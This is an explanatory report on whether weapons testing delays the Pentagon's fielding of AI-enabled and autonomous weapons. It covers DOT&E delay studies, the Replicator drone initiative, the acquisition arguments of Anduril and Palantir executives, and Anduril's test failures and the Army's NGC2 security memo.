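# Does testing slow the fielding of AI weapons? Acquisition reformers, defense technology firms and their critics

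## How the Pentagon tests weapons, and what has delayed them

Test and evaluation (T&E) means trying out a weapon and judging from the results whether it works, is safe and suits the people who will use it. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) does this before it buys a major weapon in quantity. How long this should take has become disputed now that the military is buying weapons that rely on artificial intelligence (AI).

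Reformers of military purchasing, Pentagon innovation officials and defense technology firms such as Anduril and Palantir argue that slow testing and buying rules delay fielding, when a weapon reaches the units that will use it. Former test directors, congressional auditors, watchdog groups and some lawmakers answer that tests mostly reveal faults that would have delayed or endangered the weapon anyway. People on both sides tend not to distinguish among the causes of delay, though a program can lose a year to a contract dispute, a late budget, a badly written requirement or a test.

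### From design to full production

Contractors and government engineers run developmental tests during design to find faults and check the weapon against its technical specifications. In later operational tests, ordinary troops use the weapon under realistic combat conditions before full production or deployment.

The *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) by the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice, describes when tests occur in a large program on the standard track. At a decision point called Milestone A, officials settle on a test strategy and write it into a master plan. Milestone B formally starts the program, and much of the developmental testing follows. Milestone C starts production, at first at a low rate. Testers then run the initial operational test, in which the kind of troops who will use the weapon operate units from that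 early production. The decision on full-rate production follows. Since 2020 the Pentagon has also had quicker tracks for urgent needs, prototypes and software.

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 and put it outside the services that buy the weapons. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists the office's powers in *DOD Operational Testing* (2015). A major program may not begin operational testing until DOT&E has approved its test plan. The services' own test agencies carry out the test while DOT&E monitors it. The director then reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress on whether the test was adequate, whether the weapon is effective (troops can accomplish the mission with it) and whether it is suitable (reliable, safe and supportable in the field). The director advises on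 whether to begin full production but does not make the decision. In May 2025 the Secretary ordered cuts to the office's staff.

DOT&E supervises the programs on its oversight list. The law requires major programs to be on the list, and the director may add others. According to the Defense Science Board, a program is major if it needs more than $525 million for research, development and testing or more than $3.065 billion for procurement, in 2020 dollars. A program for a cheap drone can fall below both thresholds, and DOT&E then supervises it only if the director adds it to the list.

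The Army's Spider, a networked anti-personnel munition, shows why there are two kinds of test. Its developers concentrated on technical requirements and paid little attention to whether soldiers could operate it. Soldiers could not do so in operational tests, according to DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2018). The control software was complex, and after a 2009 test the weapon was judged neither effective nor suitable. It passed in November 2012, after software upgrades and better training, and full production came seven years late.

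### The argument for speed

The reformers' best argument, which holds even if testers are not wasteful, is that a rival that fields a rougher weapon sooner also starts learning sooner. Its troops find the faults, its engineers fix them, and it may be on its third version by the time the careful side finishes testing its first. The careful side has also tested against an enemy that has since changed. The Defense Science Board concedes that years can pass between setting requirements and the final operational test, and that adversaries change in that time. Delay also gets less scrutiny than failure, because an inquiry follows when a weapon fails in the field but rarely when troops go without a weapon for five years.

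The Pentagon's record partly supports the argument. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) puts the average expected time to deliver a first capability at about 12 years across 79 major programs, up from 10 years across 82 programs in 2019. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026) reports that GAO's average had passed 12 years by mid-2026 and that several delayed programs had not set new delivery dates.

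The Defense Science Board studied an alternative approach to testing at Kessel Run, an Air Force program that writes software for air operations centers. The program averages one delivery a week, or one every 3.3 hours counting all its applications together. Testers sit with the developers, and the team routinely releases code before formal testing is complete. Bugs that users report go straight back into development. But the Board also notes that failures of this software endanger nobody directly. If a missile picks the wrong target, fixing its software afterward can't undo the harm.

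The reformers' most prominent official source is the Section 809 Panel, which worked from 2016 to 2019 and is named after the section of the defense authorization act that created it. It made 98 recommendations for streamlining Pentagon purchasing. The panel argued that the department should put acquisition on a war footing because rivals were adopting new technology faster than the department's rules allowed it to. Its chairman, David Drabkin, complained that the department does not value time, a fair criticism of any system whose budget does not record delays.

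The panel's summaries of its work cover contracts, budgets, requirements, the workforce and audits, and they appear to contain no recommendation aimed at operational testing. Recommendation 22 deals with offices that exist by statute, including DOT&E, so anyone who wants to cite the panel against DOT&E would have to find support in the wording of that recommendation. The panel is good authority for the view that the Pentagon buys too slowly and that its purchasing rules are much of the reason, but its general argument about time is not evidence that operational tests cause the delay.

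### What the delay studies counted

A test can delay a program in two ways. Test-conduct delay is time lost because testers lacked the range, target or working instruments to run the test as planned. Fault-discovery delay is time spent fixing a defect that the test revealed. The main studies of late programs rely on this distinction.

Program managers complained that testers were adding extra requirements, cost and time to their weapons programs. Ashton Carter, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, commissioned an independent team to investigate, led by retired rear admiral Kathleen Paige, according to the press account *DoD testers not to blame for delays*. Her team interviewed senior officials on both sides and found no significant evidence that testers typically did this. Separately, Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation, and its head of developmental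 testing reviewed 40 programs with significant delays. Carter and Gilmore reported both results in a joint memorandum, the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Test and Evaluation of Defense Programs* (2011). Faults found in tests had delayed 37 of the 40 programs. Testing itself had contributed to the delay of 7, but it was not the main cause in any of them.

Later that year Gilmore's office enlarged the sample to 67 by adding 27 programs that had breached the legal limits on cost growth, according to a DOT&E (2011) briefing. Gilmore published the results in an article, *Key Issues Causing Program Delays in Defense Acquisition*. DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014) used the largest sample, 115 programs. The office selected them from the 320 programs then on its oversight list, keeping those that had slipped by six months or more and had a full-production decision after 2000, and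 leaving out a few classified cases.

| Study | Late programs | Faults found in tests | Problems conducting tests | Test conduct the only cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary of Defense, June 2011 | 40 | 37 | 7 | 0 |
| Gilmore, December 2011 | 67 | 56 | 8 | 1 |
| DOT&E, 2014 | 115 | 87 | 26 | 0 |

Most programs had several problems, so the columns overlap. In the 2014 study, DOT&E also found funding, scheduling or management problems in 72 programs and manufacturing, software or integration problems in 61. Of the 87 programs with faults, 38 had them only in developmental tests, 17 only in operational tests and 32 in both.

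Problems with conducting tests affected 12 percent of the programs in Gilmore's article and 23 percent in the 2014 study, so they are more common than the often-cited 2011 figures suggest. The Navy accounted for 16 of the 26 cases in the 2014 study, many of which arose because a ship, a target or the system under test was unavailable. DOT&E's 2018 update changes little for the Army. It lists 39 late programs, up from 35 in the 2014 study. Tests found faults in 31 of the 39, and the same four programs as before had problems with conducting tests.

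Sorting programs into these categories takes judgment. Gilmore attributed only one delay to the test alone, that of the Army command system FBCB2, whose operational test slipped by a year because the unit that was to run the test had deployed. The 2014 study lists a second cause for that program's delay besides the missing test unit.

One weapon can suffer both kinds of delay. The Miniature Air Launched Decoy, a small missile that draws the fire of air defenses, was delayed because only one Pentagon range had the electronic-warfare conditions it needed, and that range was short of land, airspace and qualified people. Analysis of the test data ran more than two months late. Yet in the case notes behind the first 2011 count, DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays*, the testers credit the operational test with exposing two kinds of failure that would otherwise have appeared on the first day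 of combat. A second range would have saved time without passing those failures on to aircrews, as skipping the test would have done.

In 2015, GAO examined disputes between DOT&E and the programs it oversees. Of the 454 programs under oversight between fiscal years 2010 and 2014, military service officials believed 42 had had a significant dispute over operational testing. The disputes concerned late or refused approval of test plans, the scope of tests or the equipment they needed, cost increases that officials thought unwarranted, and how DOT&E described the results. GAO reviewed 10 of the most serious disputes and judged that DOT&E had raised valid concerns in all of them. Three were expensive or could have become so. In one, DOT&E wanted an unmanned ship for testing a new destroyer's defenses against incoming missiles, because firing them at a crewed ship would be unsafe. Cost estimates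 ranged from $320 million to $470 million. In another, DOT&E wanted to set off an underwater charge near the new carrier *Gerald R. Ford* before its first deployment, which might have delayed that deployment by one to six months.

### How much weight the counts can bear

DOT&E wrote most of this evidence about itself, and it had something at stake. When the 2014 briefing appeared, Inside Defense observed that it could help the office's supporters in Congress in an expected fight over its independence. Paige's team and GAO provide a partial check, because Carter, who commissioned the team, was responsible for buying weapons, and the services themselves nominated the disputes in GAO's review. The team relied on interviews, though, and GAO counted disputes without measuring lost time. Service officials told GAO they were concerned about how long DOT&E sometimes took to approve a test plan, but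 a slow approval that everyone had come to regard as normal would not have made GAO's list of 42 disputes.

DOT&E chose the programs in its samples because they were late. Tests presumably find faults in weapons that arrive on time, too, so without a comparison group of on-time programs, nobody can tell how unusual the late programs' problems were.

Gilmore measured each delay against the most recently published schedule, so a program that planned eighteen months of operational testing and took eighteen months shows no delay. But reformers object to those eighteen months. The studies can be used to rebut the claim that testing makes programs late, but they provide almost no evidence on whether the schedule allowed too much time for testing.

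The same measure can also make testing look worse than it was, because most of the delays are to the decision on full-rate production, and troops often have the weapon by then. The Patriot PAC-3 missile heads the Army's list with a delay of at least 17 years, after it fell short of some performance requirements in a 2002 test. The Army kept buying it in two-year lots and used Patriot in Iraq in 2003. Patriot worked against simple ballistic missiles there, but it also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three allied airmen. Full production of the Reaper drone slipped by more than seven years without affecting deliveries. About 1,300 guided artillery fuzes went to deployed forces under an urgent release three years before the full-production decision.

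DOT&E's definition of fault-discovery delay covers problems that "must be addressed before the program can move forward," and the hardest question is which faults meet that standard. A reformer can accept every number in the table and still argue that officials apply the standard too strictly, and that troops would rather have had the short-range radio than no radio. Whether that is right depends on the fault. A radio's short range is a nuisance, but a fault in a weapon that chooses its own targets can kill the wrong people before anyone has learned from it.

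Budgets and contracts also contribute to delays. Carter and Gilmore wrote in their 2011 memorandum that programs often lack the budgetary and contract flexibility to respond when a test reveals a problem. Part of the delay that the studies record as fault discovery is therefore time spent waiting for money or a contract change after engineers already knew what was wrong. Operational tests also come late, when funds are running down, and DOT&E has acknowledged that they often find problems that developmental tests should have caught.

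### Testing earlier and more often

All three counts of late programs predate today's AI weapons. In 2024 the Defense Science Board examined AI and concluded that testing tied rigidly to program milestones will not work for systems whose software and data keep changing. How fast the tests need to be depends on what the system does. The Board thought present methods generally adequate for software that recognizes major enemy equipment, such as tanks, because that equipment changes slowly. A system for defeating improvised bombs may need changes within days or hours, so machines should run most of the tests while a human tester reviews the overall results. An electronic-warfare system that adapts during a fight leaves no time for a human tester, so the Board wanted limits on what the system can take in and do, tested before deployment, and an alarm for when it meets conditions outside its training.

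The Board blamed some delays on how the Pentagon arranges its tests. Contractors test first, then government developmental testers, then operational testers, and they often hand over data clumsily. Combining these tests would save time while still meeting the purpose of each. But the Board did not conclude that less testing means faster weapons. Recent hypersonic missile programs had compressed their test plans and moved to full-scale flights without enough work on components, and most of those flights failed. Programs on the Pentagon's accelerated prototyping track had run into delays when problems surfaced later, in integration tests.

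GAO reached a similar view in December 2025. It called testing the "canary in the coal mine" because programs start from optimistic assumptions that fail when tested. But it also thought that testing does little to speed up a program if it only finds faults at the end. Officials from nearly half the programs it reviewed had not asked testers for input when drawing up their acquisition strategy, the plan for developing and buying the weapon. Some Air Force programs then spent an extra year negotiating with the contractor for the data and computer models that testers needed, which looks like a testing delay on a schedule but happened because the contract left the data out.

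In twelve of its 13 recommendations, GAO calls for the same three changes in the Secretary's office, the Air Force, the Army and the Navy. Testers should help shape the acquisition strategy, including their access to digital twins, which are virtual copies of a weapon updated to match the real one. Tests should run in repeated cycles alongside design, and test plans should include an agreement on how users will give feedback throughout. GAO also recommends that the Pentagon's acquisition chief write the testers' early role into purchasing policy.

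The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The Army and Air Force accepted all of theirs, though the Air Force said its existing policy already covered some of them. The Navy refused to require formal user agreements, saying they were unnecessary and that its programs already consult fleet operators. GAO replied that consulting operators when planning a test does not commit a program to hearing from them throughout. The Navy and the Pentagon also objected that GAO's draft unfairly blamed testing for delays, and GAO revised the text to say that the delays had several causes, including technical problems discovered late. Before the Pentagon replied in November 2025, the Secretary of Defense ordered the department to modernize its test infrastructure and reduce test oversight. The order came too late for GAO to assess.

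## Replicator: thousands of drones in two years

On August 28, 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, an initiative to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, compared with about 12 years for a major weapons program. The systems could be aircraft, boats or ground vehicles, and they were to be attritable, meaning cheap enough that losing many in combat is acceptable. Hicks wanted them to offset China's biggest advantage, its mass of ships, missiles and people, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment*. The military logic, as the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) explains it, is that many cheap drones are harder to neutralize than a few expensive aircraft or ships, and an enemy may have to spend a costly interceptor on each one.

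Much of the public record on how Replicator worked comes from people who ran it. *Move Fast and Scale* (Hicks and Sherman, 2026) is a long history by two insiders, Hicks and her speechwriter, Aaron Sherman. *Replicator and Beyond* (Brookings Institution, 2025) records a panel held a week before the deadline, where two former officials of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) spoke. DIU is the Pentagon office that buys and adapts commercial technology for military use. T.S. Allen had directed Replicator's drone effort, and Aditi Kumar had been DIU's second-in-command. All four had reasons to think well of the initiative, so the problems they admit deserve more weight than their praise.

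### How officials tried to save time

Replicator began with weapons that already existed or were nearly ready. The services nominated drones they were already developing, and Hicks chose among them. One was the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition that circles until it finds a target and dives into it. Kumar recalled that it was already in use in Ukraine while the factory was still making only single-digit quantities. Officials also backed newer firms because they wanted more suppliers in the long run, though they knew some might not reach large-scale production in time.

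They also worked in parallel. Normally a regional military command states a need, the Joint Staff verifies it and then a service does, with a memo passing from office to office. Choosing the weapons can then take one to two years. Replicator's officials confirmed needs together on a secure call while other teams worked out how many drones the factories could build, which existing contracts the Pentagon could use and where the money might come from. The senior group first met in late September 2023, and Hicks approved the first batch of systems that December.

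That group met every quarter under Hicks and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral Christopher Grady, to clear obstacles. DIU's director, Doug Beck, chaired a lower-level meeting every month. The services still did most of the buying. A decade and a half earlier, Defense Secretary Robert Gates had used a central task force to rush surveillance equipment to Iraq and Afghanistan, but Hicks and Sherman believe it made little lasting change to how the services bought weapons.

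Replicator was to cost about $1 billion over two years, but Hicks announced it too late to include it in the 2024 budget request. The Pentagon asked Congress to let it move $300 million, mostly from accounts it was slow to spend. Congress cancelled money in those accounts and put more than $200 million for Replicator into the 2024 defense appropriation. The Pentagon requested another $500 million for 2025.

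DIU bought the software for coordinating the drones separately, from seven companies. Thousands of drones are of little use to a commander if they cannot work together, and the software had to connect products from many makers. Allen's team spent about six months gathering test results and operational data held separately by different parts of the Pentagon before much of that work could start.

### What happened to testing

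Hicks denied that Replicator went into production before designs were ready. "We know what acquisition malpractice looks like," she said in 2024. The steps she said ran in parallel were approvals. Neither her history nor the two DIU officials mention a test that Replicator cancelled or shortened. Kumar told the Brookings Institution audience that each part of the Pentagon did its usual job, only faster and with more cooperation. The research and engineering office was in charge of testing.

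People learned about faults at a different stage. Some candidates had already been through field trials under the Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve, a program for trying out prototypes. Only nine of the program's first 23 projects proved mature enough to hand to the services. Kumar described scaling up production of the Switchblade while reports came back from the battlefield, and adapting the weapon as it came off the line.

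Hicks and Sherman cite the mine-resistant trucks that Gates rushed to Iraq as an encouraging precedent. The Pentagon produced, tested and fielded the trucks at the same time, and GAO judged the program a success. But GAO also noted that the trucks used only proven technology. The same could be said of some of Replicator's airframes, but hardly of software meant to coordinate large groups of drones.

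Other faults emerged after delivery. Allen recalled an Army brigade commander whose unit had no modern drones when he took over. In later exercises, the commander counted Replicator's drones among his most lethal weapons, but his staff then spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing. Exercises are a good place to find such faults, provided they happen before a war.

It isn't clear how much of this DOT&E supervised. Replicator's $1 billion, divided among many systems, was too little to put any of them on the oversight list automatically.

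Hicks's complaint was about coordination. In her history, testers are one of many groups, including requirements officials, information officers and budget authorities, that could each stop a program but not approve it alone. She and Sherman allow that those checks might be vital to getting the right weapon. Testing isn't on their list of what slows the Pentagon down, though they don't present the list as complete. It covers labor shortages, fragile supply chains, slow software adoption, poor contract management, the budget process and barriers to new suppliers. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Defense Officials Report Progress on Replicator Initiative* (2023), Beck talked about matching systems to what commanders needed.

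Kumar defended testing. DIU had set up a campaign to test the drones and their software together in increasingly complex combinations, and it was still under way in August 2025. She said the testers were learning a lot and "blowing up some boats." She considered this a normal part of testing.

Officials also said that the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, still applied. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Hicks called the policy clear and well established and said that a human is always responsible for the use of force, according to The Hill's *Pentagon's new AI drone initiative seeks 'game-changing shift' to global defense* (2023). But Public Citizen's *14 Civil Society Groups Call on the Pentagon To Clarify Replicator Program* called for a statement that Replicator would involve no autonomous weapons. In January 2026 the Congressional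 Research Service still listed compliance with the directive as a question for Congress. Kumar listed working through the directive among the tasks remaining for future, more autonomous systems.

### Hundreds by the deadline

When Allen left in June 2025, Replicator had delivered hundreds of drones and had thousands more on contract. He loosely called this "mission accomplished," but the goal had been to field thousands, and the drones on contract had not yet been fielded. The Congressional Research Service also reports hundreds, but its figure comes from the panel at which Allen spoke, so both sources rely on a single count, taken two months before the August deadline. Hicks and Sherman, who left the Pentagon in January 2025, say they cannot tell whether the initiative met its goal by August or has met it since.

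Nor does the Congressional Research Service give a cause for the shortfall. The participants mention several, without saying how much each one mattered.

Production was the most obvious limit on the number of drones. AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade, had shutdowns in early 2025 because of high winds and wildfires in Southern California, and some of the newer firms were still building up their factories. Cost also limited the numbers. Kumar contrasted American drones at $150,000 to $200,000 apiece with a target of $10,000 to $50,000. Funding was late as well. Congress passed the 2024 defense budget six months into the fiscal year and passed no regular defense appropriation for 2025, which largely froze spending in its existing lines. A July 2025 law provided $500 million for attritable systems, but Replicator's deadline was only weeks away.

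Some of the nominated systems also needed more engineering before factories could build them in quantity. In hindsight, Kumar thought the hard problem was software. She said she had started out trying to get more hardware delivered and wished she had thought about software earlier. Coordinating more than about 30 drones is much harder than coordinating fewer. This explains why drones that have been delivered may not yet work together as a fleet, but it does less to explain why so few were delivered, since a factory can ship a drone before the swarming software is finished.

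Testing is not the main obstacle in any of these accounts. Kumar came closest to saying it was when the moderator asked about the next five to ten years. She expected the constraint to be whether the Pentagon, as an organization, could prototype, test and field systems fast enough to understand them and become comfortable using them. A reformer could fairly quote that as a complaint about slow testing, but Kumar wanted much more testing, with the Pentagon buying far more drones and wearing them out in tests and training.

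Outside experts had foreseen some of this. In October 2023 Representative Mike Gallagher opened a hearing of the House Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation by asking what Replicator was and whether it could work. William Greenwalt, a military analyst, testified that the acquisition system was "simply not capable" of meeting the timetable except in very limited circumstances, and then only outside the normal budgeting rules. The appropriations came late, which partly supports his view, although Hicks did get the first money through regular channels.

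In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, Bryan Clark urged the Pentagon to concentrate on integrating uncrewed systems into the main force instead of on long-term research. He wanted machines to communicate directly because he thought that, in most missions, more involvement by human operators was more likely to reduce performance than to improve it. Kumar's later remarks about software suggest that Clark had picked the right problem. Integration also needs a great deal of testing, since a drone that works well alone may behave differently in a group of fifty.

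### Was the number the point?

Replicator's defenders say the drone count is the wrong measure because the initiative was meant to change how the Pentagon buys. They were saying this before the result was known. In September 2023, Hicks said the initiative was about "driving culture change just as much as technology change," according to the U.S. Department of War. Kumar found that a concrete delivery target forced officials to solve problems they had discussed for years, such as cybersecurity at small suppliers, for which the Pentagon now has a process.

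The defense is reasonable, but it is much harder to check than a count of drones. The best evidence for it is that the next administration continued the effort. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised the initiative's "enormous strides" in June 2025, and Hicks and Sherman estimate that the July 2025 law put $4 billion to $8 billion into expanding the same kinds of weapons. On the other hand, Hicks had left buying to the services so that new habits would take hold there. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hegseth put a single manager in charge of uncrewed weapons and defenses against them. That office took authority away from the services, according to *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (Scanlon, 2026). Hegseth would have had less reason to do this if Replicator had already changed how the services buy.

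### The successors

When the two years were up, Replicator's drone work moved to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new division under Special Operations Command. The Wall Street Journal reported that delays were one reason for the move. Replicator's second effort, to shoot down small drones, went to a separate task force, which announced its first purchase in January 2026. In December 2025 Admiral Samuel Paparo, commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, said the original initiative was "very much alive" and that his forces were using its systems in exercises.

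In a further reorganization, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, 2026, to bring together and improve the military's drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command is due to start work in late 2027 (Trevithick, 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*). An internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for organizing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

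Replicator made its first choices from nominations by the services. The Drone Dominance program, which buys small drones in bulk, instead has manufacturers compete in trials that the Pentagon calls Gauntlets, and the best performers get the orders. The Pentagon named the winners of the second Gauntlet in September 2026 and plans to buy about 60,000 drones from them, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). The military also runs contests called Top Drone, which officials describe partly as a way to test new systems and share tactics, according to *Pentagon taps USNDA to head its 'Top Drone' competitions* (DefenseScoop, 2026).

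This is a faster form of testing, and in one respect better than the standard track, because the Pentagon gets the results while it can still reject a bad design. Repeated rounds also suit a technology that changes every few months. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) describes the appeal of uncrewed systems that cost a tiny fraction of what today's military platforms do but are good enough for their part of a mission. But a competition only ranks the entrants, and the best of them might still fail an operational test. If a Gauntlet misses a fault in a winning design, the Pentagon could buy thousands of copies before a unit discovers it.

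## Anduril, Palantir and the example of Ukraine

Palantir sells data-analysis software. Anduril, which Palmer Luckey, Brian Schimpf and others founded in 2017, makes drones and other weapons, and Lattice, the software that connects them. Both firms argue that the Pentagon must buy faster, and both would earn more if it did. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) lists contracts worth $100 million and $159 million for Anduril and $480 million for Palantir. Most of what their executives have published concerns contracts, budgets and requirements, and some of it calls for more testing.

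### What the executives object to

Anduril's manifesto, "Rebooting the Arsenal of Democracy" (2022), traces the problem to Robert McNamara, the defense secretary who introduced the Pentagon's planning and budgeting system in the 1960s. Acquisition Talk's *Anduril releases mission document* (2022) lists five causes of failure that the firm identified: long bureaucratic processes, onerous specifications, too little spending on internal research, a preference for good proposals over good performance, and tolerance of prolonged failure. None of the five mentions testing, although a slow test might count as a bureaucratic process. The manifesto's five main recommendations do not mention testing either. They cover software, competitions, data rights, contract timelines and the use of existing programs.

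In *Statement of Brian Schimpf*, Anduril's chief executive repeated the case to a House subcommittee (Schimpf, 2023). He asked the Pentagon to choose between working products in "bake-offs" instead of comparing written proposals, and to give the winner a substantial contract immediately. His complaint is about how the Pentagon awards contracts, and his remedy is a kind of test. The Drone Dominance program's Gauntlets now work in much the same way.

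Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, published "The Defense Reformation" in October 2024 as a list of 18 theses and later attached it to his *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Committee* (Sankar, 2025). His main target is monopsony, a market with only one buyer. He argues that the Pentagon, as the only customer, dictates requirements in too much detail and drives away companies that could sell elsewhere. It also relies on cost-plus contracts, which reimburse a contractor's costs and add a fee, so finishing early brings no reward. Sankar wants officials to be able to move money between projects within two months instead of two years. He also complains that Palantir has waited twenty years for access to the top-secret network from its own offices, a delay caused by security rules.

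None of the 18 theses is about testing. The most relevant passage is about Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built the Navy's nuclear submarines and wrote many of the safety standards he then enforced. Sankar uses Rickover to argue against separating the people who write requirements from the people who deliver weapons. One could extend the argument to independent testers, though Sankar doesn't. But Rickover was famously strict about safety, and a system that lets managers check their own work needs all of them to be as strict as he was.

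*How AI Is Changing Warfare with Brian Schimpf, CEO of Anduril* (George and Schimpf, 2025), Schimpf's interview with an Anduril investor, contains the clearest attack on how the Pentagon tests. Schimpf said that China runs hundreds of hypersonic weapon tests a year and the United States runs four. He argued that because there are so few tests, each one has to go well, so engineers spend more time and money preparing, which leaves enough for even fewer tests. This is a good argument for testing more. It also fits the Defense Science Board's account of hypersonic programs that went to full-scale flights too early, since engineers with only a few flights are tempted to try everything at once.

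Later in the interview, Schimpf complained that whenever something goes wrong, the Pentagon adds an office to "check the homework" and say no. He would let program offices field what they develop and answer only to senior leaders for the risks. He did not name DOT&E, which cannot veto production anyway. But his proposal does threaten independent testing, because the official responsible for meeting the schedule would also decide how much testing was enough. Former test directors would object to that far more than to hundreds of hypersonic flights.

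### Anduril's failures in tests

Anduril defended its test record in November 2025 after two critical reports, The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) and Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. According to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, the Journal described three incidents from that year. In May, more than a dozen drone boats running Lattice stopped automatically during a Navy exercise because they had not followed their instructions. In August, a mechanical problem damaged the engine of Fury, an uncrewed fighter jet, before a planned flight. The same month, an interceptor drone crashed in Oregon and started a 22-acre fire.

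Reuters reported on an Air Force summary of tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida that November. In one test, an aircraft released an Altius, a winged drone for surveillance or attack, and the drone nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground. A second Altius spiraled to earth in a separate test soon afterward.

Anduril replied in a blog post, "We do fail … a lot," according to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. The company said that more than 200 engineers at six sites run thousands of tests a year and that the press had picked out a few. As an example of a quick fix, it described a software problem that made the launch tube recoil dangerously during checks before an Altius demonstration. The team paused, found the cause and flew the drone successfully two days later, a delay that would be classed as fault discovery in the terms used for the Pentagon's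 late programs.

Madeline Hart, Sankar's co-author on a book about defense, put the general case well when she wrote that an explosion is better on the test range than on the battlefield. Test directors have said much the same for decades. Schimpf was less conciliatory, telling Albergotti (2025), in *Anduril CEO*, that established contractors were "gonna fight dirty" to knock Anduril down. He may have been right, but the contractors' motives don't change whether a drone crashed.

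Luckey said the boats had stopped correctly after a faulty command. Anduril wrote in its post that the cause was a software fault, which engineers fixed before testing resumed, though several boats had to be towed back to shore. Stopping is the safe response to a faulty command, and an exercise is the right place to discover the problem. Still, more than a dozen boats stopped, and boats that run the same software can all have the same fault. An enemy who learned how to trigger it could disable many boats at once.

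Luckey's defense of the fire was weaker. TBPN Digest (2025), which summarizes a technology talk show, reports that he said the fire covered 0.0002 percent of the test site. The fire burned 22 acres, so the site would have to cover about 11 million acres, roughly a sixth of Oregon. He was presumably counting all the land under the range's airspace. The size of the range also does not explain why the interceptor crashed.

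The harder problem for Anduril is that it had already told customers Altius was ready for battle. It said it had sent hundreds to Ukraine, and Luckey had delivered a first batch to Taiwan three months before the Eglin crashes. On the day of the Air Force demonstration, the Pentagon announced another purchase of Altius drones, worth up to $50 million. Crashes during development are a normal way to learn, but a crash of a model that customers already own may mean that their drones have the same fault. Which was the case at Eglin depends on what the Air Force was trying to do. Anduril's spokeswoman, Shannon Prior, said that the company pushes its systems to the limit in tests, and the Air Force declined to say more.

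### What 2,000 flight hours can show

Prior also told Reuters that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours in tests, demonstrations and deployments. She gave no results, and Reuters could not find out how many test flights had failed.

The Altius drones' failure rate cannot be calculated from their 2,000 flight hours alone, because the calculation requires the number of failures and the number of attempts. If the average flight lasted two hours, the drones would have made 1,000 flights, and their failure rate would be 0.2 percent with two crashes or 20 percent with 200.

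Flight hours are an especially poor measure when launch is risky, as it seems to have been at Eglin. One drone that circles for four hours adds as much to the total as eight that fly for half an hour each, but it launches only once. The total also combines demonstrations with combat flights, which are much harder.

Anduril's thousands of tests a year don't provide the missing number either, because they cover everything the company makes. Its figures for Ghost X, a small reconnaissance helicopter, are more useful. One Army brigade flew it for more than 200 hours in nearly 400 sorties. Anduril did not say how many of those sorties ended in a crash or a failed mission, which would let readers calculate a failure rate. It said instead that the brigade performed "300 percent more effectively" against its opponents in an exercise than units without Ghost X did. That figure may reflect a real advantage,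 but it depends on how the Army measured effectiveness.

A Ghost X drone spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during an exercise in Germany in early 2025. Anduril blamed a rotor problem, which it said it had since fixed. A spokesman for the Army's 10th Mountain Division said the drone had performed strongly in cold, in heat and at high altitude but needed better power management in extreme cold.

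### The Army's command network

Two months before the press reports on Anduril's drones, a dispute began over the software for Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), an Army network that gives commanders and soldiers a shared, current picture of the battlefield. Anduril leads one of the teams building it, with Palantir, Microsoft and smaller firms as partners. The team had a prototype working in a battlefield test eight weeks after winning the contract, a pace few Pentagon programs could match.

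On September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, a technology chief in the Army's information office, wrote an internal memo telling the Army to treat the NGC2 prototype as "very high risk." Anyone with a login could open every application and all the data, whatever their security clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did. It also hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not checked. One had 25 serious code vulnerabilities, and three others each had over 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment. Chiulli thought an enemy could get in and stay undetected. He blamed "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight," as Pomerleau reports in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

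Anduril called the memo an "outdated snapshot" and said it had fixed the problems in the normal course of development. A Palantir spokesperson said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in Palantir's platform, but Chiulli's criticism was broader and concerned the whole system. Luckey argued that the Army had ordered the prototype to show that sensors and weapons could work together, and that access controls were added weeks later as planned. He also suspected a competitor of leaking the memo, according to an October summary by TBPN Digest (2025).

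Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the review had helped the Army and the vendor find and reduce the risks quickly. According to dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2*, the next exercise went ahead on September 15 "without delay." If so, a severe security review did not delay the program, which supports testing early rather than skipping it. Garciga also said that cybersecurity has to come early in the process, which is hard to reconcile with Luckey's view that it could reasonably wait until the prototype had shown it could connect things.

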